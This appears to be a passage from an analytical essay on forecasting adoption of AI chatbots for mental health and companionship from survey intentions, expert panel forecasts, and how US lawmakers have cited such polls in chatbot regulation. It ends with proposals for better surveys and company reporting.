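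The forecast depends most on the rate for people who said no. Raising that rate by 10 percentage points would add 7 points to the forecast, while the same increase would add 1.6 points for current users and 1.4 points for people who said they would start.

If every rate were wrong by the same proportion, the error in retention would matter most, because current users account for 12.8 of the forecast's 20.5 points. A one-fifth error in retention moves the forecast by 2.6 points, compared with 0.7 for a one-fifth error in the rate for people who said no. But a forecaster is unlikely to know the rate for people who said no to within a fifth, since it could be half or double the central value.

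A pollster could reduce this uncertainty by asking people who say no how likely they are to use AI, as Juster did with car buyers. If 50 of the 70 points came from people who saw no chance and 20 from people who saw some, the forecaster could give each group its own rate.

Setting all three rates low gives 13%, and setting them all high gives 30%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a range of about 16% to 26% would be more reasonable. But the errors may be correlated, because a much better chatbot would keep more current users and attract more new ones.

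### Correcting for hidden use

If KFF's next survey decides the outcome, the 20.5% needs no correction for denial, because KFF won't count people who hide their use as users. A forecaster estimating actual use has to add them. If 10% of users deny using AI, actual use is 20.5% ÷ 0.9, or about 23%, and if 30% deny it, actual use is about 29%.

False claims of AI use can offset denials by users. If 3% of non-users falsely say they use AI and 10% of users deny it, true use is about 20%.

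People who use AI but deny it also affect the conversion rates. If 16% of adults report using AI and a fifth of all users deny it, true use is 20%, and the survey counts the other 4% of adults as non-users. If a quarter of that group became willing to admit it next year, reported use would rise by one point even if nobody had started using AI. Conversion rates calculated from repeated surveys already include these people, so anyone forecasting self-reported use should leave them in.

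### Widening the range

Respondents answer with today's chatbots in mind, and these can change a great deal within a year. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

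Better software skills don't necessarily make a chatbot more appealing to someone who is depressed. But a forecaster should expect respondents' idea of the product to become outdated. The forecast should also leave more room for adoption above the central estimate than below it, unless new restrictions or a scandal seem likely.

Forecast errors also grow with time. Suppose the rates in the example stayed the same, with 9.2% of all non-users starting each year. Use would be 20.5% after one year and 29% after five. If the rate among people who said no were 12% instead of 5%, so that 15% of all non-users started each year, use would be 25% after one year and 40% after five. The gap between the two forecasts grows from about five percentage points to 11.

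Real rates would change as the most willing people adopted and left the pool of non-users. A forecaster looking more than a year or two ahead would therefore gain more from new polls than from a more elaborate calculation.

### What experts forecast for companionship

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. One question was what proportion of American adults "will self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily". The experts saw a starting figure of 6% from July 2025.

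| Date | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts' forecasts | Typical expert's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10% | 8–15% | 7–15% |
| 1 January 2031 | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| 1 January 2041 | 30% | 16–40% | 15–45% |

The last column shows the median low and high forecasts. Each expert gave a low figure that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and a high figure that they thought had a 25% chance of being too low. The experts were therefore unsure of their own forecasts, and they also disagreed with each other. One in ten expected more than 60% of adults to report daily use by 2041.

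Forecasters who had been highly accurate in earlier competitions gave answers similar to the experts'. The general public expected less growth, with a median of 20% for 2041 and the middle half of answers between 11% and 32%.

The experts' median forecasts rise by about 1.6 points a year until 2031 and about 1.5 after that. The public's forecast for 2041 implies a rise of about 0.9 points a year.

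Experts who gave high forecasts cited loneliness, more capable AI companions and the spread of AI into phones, cars and glasses. Some thought today's young people would carry their habits into later life. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Experts who gave low forecasts doubted that AI could replace human contact and expected stigma and regulation to limit its use. One equated the market with the quarter of adults who go to therapy.

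That last argument depends on what counts as companionship. Therapy might be a reasonable limit for people seeking treatment, but it leaves out someone who chats with AI while cooking. The Facebook comparison is too broad, because people joined Facebook to keep up with people they already knew.

### What resolving by self-report changes

The forecasts are about what adults will tell pollsters. Murphy and colleagues omit this condition in their abstract, where they write that AI will "provide daily companionship for 15% of adults". The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has had to correct a related problem. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after readers objected to how it had described a different question, which asked experts to predict responses to a future survey.

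Reported use can rise much faster than true use if stigma fades. Suppose 10% of adults already use AI for companionship daily and 40% of them deny it. A poll would find 6%. If the share who deny it fell to 10%, the poll would find 9%, even with no new users. That three-point increase is a third of the rise that experts expect by 2031. Panellists who expected stigma to decline should therefore have raised their forecasts to account for both new users and existing users who would start to admit it.

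Careless answers have the opposite effect and understate growth. If 3% of people who don't use AI daily for companionship say they do, an initial reported figure of 6% corresponds to true use of about 3%, and a later one of 15% to about 12%. True use would have grown fourfold while reported use grew 2.5-fold.

The starting figure is uncertain. It came from AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), whose margin of error would be about 1.7 points for a share as small as 6%. Pew later found that only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship at any frequency. If the panel had started from Pew's figure, many experts would probably have made lower forecasts.

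The rules for settling the forecast could also create an apparent rise in use. AP-NORC asked only about "companionship" and let respondents define it, while Murphy and colleagues will accept a national poll about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". In Pew's survey, emotional support or advice was more than twice as common as companionship, so a poll that included it could show a large rise even if habits hadn't changed.

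Elon University's 27% doesn't qualify because it covers use over six months, not daily use. But Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) describes those respondents as having "social interactions" with AI, so a future version that asked about daily use might qualify. If several polls qualify, the Institute will use the most recent reliable one. If none does, it will run its own online survey of at least 1,000 adults, with wording as close as possible to that of earlier polls. Wide wording doesn't guarantee a high result, since the British survey used similarly wide wording and found 4% daily use.

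The Forecasting Research Institute has published later rounds of the panel, but their main findings include no new companionship forecast. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, covered AI's overall impact. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers wave 9, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers wave 10, which ended on 7 July.

Experts who answered both the first wave and wave 8 raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. They might raise their companionship forecasts too. In wave 8, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, but they could believe this without expecting many people to use AI for company.

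### Do intentions add anything to the trend?

A usage trend includes people who started using chatbots without planning to, and it reflects past improvements in the technology. A survey question about intentions misses much of both. The reasons Murphy and colleagues quote for the companionship forecasts include current use, loneliness and comparisons with other technologies, but no survey of what people plan to do.

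A trend can't show when growth will slow, or whether the remaining non-users differ from people who have already started. For wireless telephones, forecasts based on stated intentions improved on a forecast of no change by about a third, while forecasts that continued half of the past trend hardly improved on it. A new use of AI may also have no past trend to continue.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 2,502 adults who didn't use chatbots how likely they were to use one in the next 12 months. This is close to the question a forecaster needs, though it covers any use of a chatbot rather than use for health, companionship or advice specifically.

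| Answer | Share of non-users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very likely | 4% | 2% |
| Somewhat likely | 16% | 8% |
| Not sure | 12% | 6% |
| Not too likely | 27% | 14% |
| Not at all likely | 40% | 20% |

Chatbot use had risen from 33% to 49% in 18 months, or nearly 11 points a year, although Pew changed its wording in between. ChatGPT use rose at a similar rate, from 23% in early 2024 to 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026, although there was a similar change in wording before the last figure. If overall chatbot use kept rising at the same rate, about 60% of adults would use chatbots by February 2027.

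That would require a net gain of about a fifth of non-users. Only a fifth said they were even somewhat likely to start, so almost all of them would have to start, or many others would. Applying conversion weights of 60%, 30%, 15%, 6% and 2% to the five answers in the table would add about six points. If 5% of current users stopped, the forecast would be 52%.

Pew found 51% in June, which is compatible with either forecast. By February 2027, the two forecasts, 52% and 60%, should be far enough apart for a repeat survey to show which was closer. Interviewing the same non-users again would be more useful, because it would show what share of those who gave each answer had become users.

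Until then, the trend deserves more weight than stated intentions when pollsters have measured use at least twice with similar questions, because it includes unplanned adoption, which is important for AI. When few non-users expect to start, a forecaster should lower the forecast but still base it mainly on the trend. Giving the trend two-thirds of the weight would put chatbot use at about 57%. That weighting is a judgement, since no study has yet compared the two methods for AI.

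### Why no single discount works

The right multiplier for an intention share depends on how many people said yes, so a rule such as "halve the intention share" won't suit every poll. It roughly fits the mental-health example, where 14% of adults said they would start and the forecast has 7.7% starting, a multiplier of 0.55. With the same conversion rates and the same 16% of current users, the multiplier would be 1.09 if 5% had said they would start and 0.36 if 40% had.

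The multiplier also depends on the forecast's time horizon and on whether the outcome is trying AI once or using it every day. In the earlier cases, such as Huntington's tests and vaccines, multipliers ranged from 0.04 to 1.4.

The tables below give rough adjustments. "Measured" means researchers observed the figure, often for another product. "Judged" means the figure is an informed guess.

| Question | Adjustment | Rough size | Basis |
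|---|---|---|---|
| Have you used AI for this? | Start here, then subtract people who will stop | 10–40% of users a year | Judged |
| Have you used it, or do you plan to? | Separate users and discount only planners | 50–80% off the planners | Judged |
| How likely are you to, on a 0–10 scale? | Average the answers and raise the result | 5 points over six months | Measured once, for cars |
| Do you intend to? (cars) | Count some of each group | 44% of yes, 1% of no | Measured in one survey |
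| Will you within a year? (AI) | Count some of each group | 15–50% of yes, 2–12% of no | Judged |
| Would you consider it? | Discount yes answers more heavily | Count 10–30% of yes | Judged |
| Would you want it if you needed help? | Multiply by the share who will need help | 75% off if a quarter will | Judged |
| Are you comfortable with it? | Do not convert | No usable figure | Judged |

The domain then affects which rates are plausible.

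| Domain | Direction | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information, monthly | Up from current use | 6 points a year | Measured, 2024–26 |
| Mental-health information, past year | Probably up from current use | 0–10 points in a year | Judged |
| Companionship, ever tried | Above the intention share | Add 2–5% of those who say no | Judged |
| Companionship, daily | Slowly up from current use | 1–2 points a year | Judged, from the expert panel |
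| Personal advice | Above the intention share | Add 5–15% of those who say no | Judged |
| A test with a frightening result | Below the intention share | Multiply by 0.2–0.4 | Measured, for Huntington's |
| Any stigmatised use, if the outcome is true use | Up from reported use | 3.5 points on average | Measured, mostly outside AI |

These adjustments overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't apply all of them in turn.

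## What should policymakers conclude from such polls?

Policymakers use polls on AI to estimate how many people will use a product, and so face its risks and benefits, and to learn what the public wants the law to allow. Discounting for people who don't follow through applies only to the estimate of use. If 14% of adults say they will use a chatbot for their mental health, some of them won't. But people who say they want the government to regulate AI aren't predicting their own behaviour, so there is no conversion rate to apply to a figure such as 60%.

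### Wanting rules for a product you use

Someone who uses a chatbot as a therapist can also want the government to regulate it, just as drivers can support speed limits. They might want the chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, or they might use it only because they can't get an appointment with a human therapist. Policymakers therefore can't infer from people's use that they approve of the product as it is, or from their support for regulation that they will stop using it.

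Many young adults who use chatbots are also pessimistic about AI. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, so at least 14% were in both groups.

Polls about regulation are less useful to policymakers when they don't name a specific rule. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites an Ipsos survey in which 60% of Americans favoured government regulation to ensure that AI outputs do not cause harm. Few people would object to that aim, and the result doesn't show how many would support a ban, an age limit or a warning label. A more useful question would name a rule and its drawback, for example whether companion apps should exclude children if that means adults have to prove their age.

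Lawmakers could also mistake doubts about the government for opposition to regulation. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The change of president between the two surveys probably explains much of these changes. Many of the people who doubt the government may want stricter rules.

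### What lawmakers' figures measured

Pew asked separately about two uses of chatbots and found that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. JCOTS wrote that Pew had found 14% using them for companionship or emotional support, but Pew did not publish that figure. Adding the two shares counts twice anyone who does both, so the true share is between 10% and 14%, or 27 million to 38 million of about 270 million American adults.

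The mistake barely weakens the commission's argument. JCOTS cited the figure to show that people turn to chatbots for support, and 10% would support that point as well as 14%. It recommended legislation mainly because some users had suffered severe harm and companies had released too little information. The mistake would matter more to an official using the 14% to decide how many crisis counsellors to hire.

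When Missouri Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, he said, "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products" (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The likely source is Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, which doesn't support a claim about current use among all children.

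That survey covered ages 13 to 17, which is five of the 18 years of childhood. If no younger child had used a companion, the 72% would amount to about 20% of all children. "Now using" is also stronger than "have used at least once". Government Technology reports that 52% of the teenagers used companions at least a few times a month and 21% a few times a week. Common Sense Media's chief executive made a similar change in a statement supporting a California bill that the organisation sponsored, saying that "3 in 4 teens are using social AI companions".

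The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Senators may have had good reasons to support it, since a product can be dangerous enough to ban even if few children use it. But the survey can't show that most American children have an AI companion.

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An analysis for lawmakers, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), cited MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% for mental health or personal issues. Because these are shares of users, they help explain why people use the products but not how many people do. The committee reasonably used them to explain why.

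A year later the committee analysed a bill with stricter rules for children. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, with 24% using them at least weekly and 11% daily. The bill would by default limit a child to two hours a day with a companion chatbot, so the share who use one daily is a better guide to how many teenagers the limit would affect than the share who have ever tried one.

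A death linked to a product is enough reason to investigate it, however many people use it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began its inquiry into companion chatbots without relying on a survey. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to provide information. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) justifies the inquiry by citing a 16-year-old's suicide, the resulting lawsuit and news reports. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) also relies on news reports.

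The inquiry could produce better estimates of exposure than the polls. Holyoak wrote that the Commission wanted to know which age groups use companion chatbots, how long each group spends with them and how common sexually themed conversations with minors are.

### Small percentages and hidden groups

One per cent of American adults is about 2.7 million people, so a use that looks negligible in a poll can still need a public health response. An even smaller share can matter if the harm is serious. The California committee's 2026 analysis cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, that is 0.07% of them. At that rate, only about two of the 2,605 chatbot users in Pew's February survey would have shown such signs.

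A national average can also hide the people lawmakers most want to protect. Pew's 10% and 4% exclude minors because the survey covered only adults. JCOTS does cite a survey of young people by researchers at RAND and Harvard, in which 13.1%, or about 5.4 million, had used generative AI for mental health advice. JCOTS discusses this figure in its section on minors, but the figure also includes people aged 18 and over, 22.2% of whom had used AI this way. If they made up two-fifths of the young people covered, the rate among minors would be about 7%, and only about 1.7 million of the 5.4 million would be under 18.

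Isolated adults are harder to find. About 200 people in Pew's survey used chatbots for companionship. If one in ten of them had almost no human contact, that would be about 20 people, too few for a useful estimate. Isolated people may also be less likely to join a survey panel. Pew's cumulative response rate, which counts everyone it originally tried to recruit, was 3%. Weighting the answers by age or education doesn't necessarily correct for loneliness.

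Averages of time spent can also hide how use is distributed. An average of ten minutes a day could mean that everyone talks to a chatbot for ten minutes, or that 5% of people talk to it for more than three hours and the rest never do. Regulators should therefore ask companies for the number of users above certain levels of daily use, as well as the average.

### The cost of each error

If policymakers underestimate how many people will use AI, harm can build up before anyone is monitoring it. JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and suggests that the state start collecting data on mental health crises associated with digital harms. A state that waits until use is widespread will have no earlier figures for comparison. Similarly, JCOTS notes that much of the evidence on how social media platforms performed came out only through whistleblowers,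 journalists and lawsuits.

If policymakers expect too many users, they may rush to restrict a service that some people rely on because they can't get other care. According to Government Technology, Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told a California Senate committee that a proposed ban could keep young people from AI tools that provide tutoring, support health care and "even help youth in crisis". Downey represents companies that would have to comply, and the testimony doesn't prove that chatbots help. But uninsured adults are about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health advice, so some users probably have no alternative.

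Policymakers can't decide whether to restrict a product from the number of users alone. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and a ban would prevent serious harm to 1,000 of them but take away the only support available to 20,000. If two million people used it, both numbers would double and the choice would be just as hard. The number of users matters more for deciding how many crisis staff to hire, or whether a fixed cost such as an annual audit is worth paying.

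Lawmakers choosing between a ban and milder safeguards need to know how much harm and benefit each product causes per user, and what people would use instead. JCOTS cites a test of 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent emergencies, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. Moving teenagers from companion apps to ChatGPT might therefore make them safer, but cutting them off from both might leave some without anyone to ask for help.

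The harm from overestimating or underestimating adoption also depends on the rule. A requirement to refer suicidal users to a crisis line does little harm if fewer people use the product than expected, so it makes sense to plan for the upper end of a forecast. A ban based on an inflated figure can do more harm, so lawmakers should want firmer evidence for it.

### Evidence worth commissioning

Governments could start with a survey of a probability sample, repeated with the same wording. The sample would have to be large to detect small changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in companionship use from 4% to 5%, each of two surveys would need about 6,700 people, more than Pew's 5,119. Detecting a rise to 6% would take only about 1,900 people per survey. When the wording has to change, governments should ask random halves of the sample the old and new questions, so that they can separate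 the effect of the new wording from a change in use.

Pollsters should survey some of the same respondents again a year later. Forecasters could then replace most of the guesses in the adjustment tables with measured rates. Pollsters should also leave out the intentions question for a random part of the sample, in case answering it affects what people do.

JCOTS reports that the SAFE BOTs Act, now before Congress, would direct the health secretary to run a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health. The study could provide the evidence on harm and benefit that polls lack, but chatbots may change a lot in four years, so the researchers should publish results every year. The bill would also stop states from passing laws on the same matters, so they couldn't act on the results.

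A third part would be a module for sensitive questions, which respondents should answer privately on a screen. Pollsters should ask whether anyone else is in the room, and should ask about specific acts, such as telling a chatbot that they feel lonely, as well as about "companionship". Teenagers need particular care, because a parent who consents to the survey may also expect to see the answers. List experiments would be too imprecise for a use that only 4% of people report.

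Companies would supply the fourth part. Each could report how many users it has in each age group, how many sought emotional support in the past month and how many spent more than two hours a day chatting. A survey would still be necessary, because three companies would each count someone who uses all three of their chatbots, and because company data have the other gaps described earlier.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to send reports of this kind to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in 2025 required operators to report how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts. That number doesn't show how many people had such thoughts, so a useful report would also give that figure and the total number of users.

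### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Industry groups led by TechNet objected to SB 243 partly because reporting and audits would be expensive for general-purpose chatbots and do little to reduce risk. The committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detect signs of self-harm and refer users to help, so they presumably count such cases. This answers the objection to reporting better than the objection to audits, which cost extra even when a company has the data.

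Small companies have more reason to object to audits, because an audit takes a larger share of their income. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. Such a threshold spares start-ups but could exempt a small companion app with very dependent users. The public survey should ask which products people use, so that officials can spot a small app that is causing concern.

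Industry groups argued that identifying minors would require intrusive age checks. The committee answered that SB 243 required a general warning to all users, so operators did not have to identify minors for that purpose. Statistics by age do require an estimate of each user's age. OpenAI already uses a model to predict which users are under 18, so it could report estimated age bands, with error rates, without asking everyone for identity documents. SB 243 bars identifiers and personal information from the reports, and agencies could withhold any figure that covers only a few people.

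Deleting conversations protects privacy but makes the statistics harder to check. By default, SB 1119 would require operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours. A company could count requests for emotional support before deleting them, but an auditor could not later check the count against the original conversations. Auditors could instead test the counting method on conversations from consenting users or on invented ones.

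Companies may also want to keep usage figures from competitors. SB 1119 would make audit reports confidential but let California's attorney general share them with researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. The attorney general would have to create a process for researchers to study anonymised, combined audit data. That protects trade secrets, but if only approved researchers can see the data, the public has to trust their account of it. The number of teenagers who use a chatbot every day reveals little about how the company built it, so regulators could publish that figure and keep the technical details confidential.
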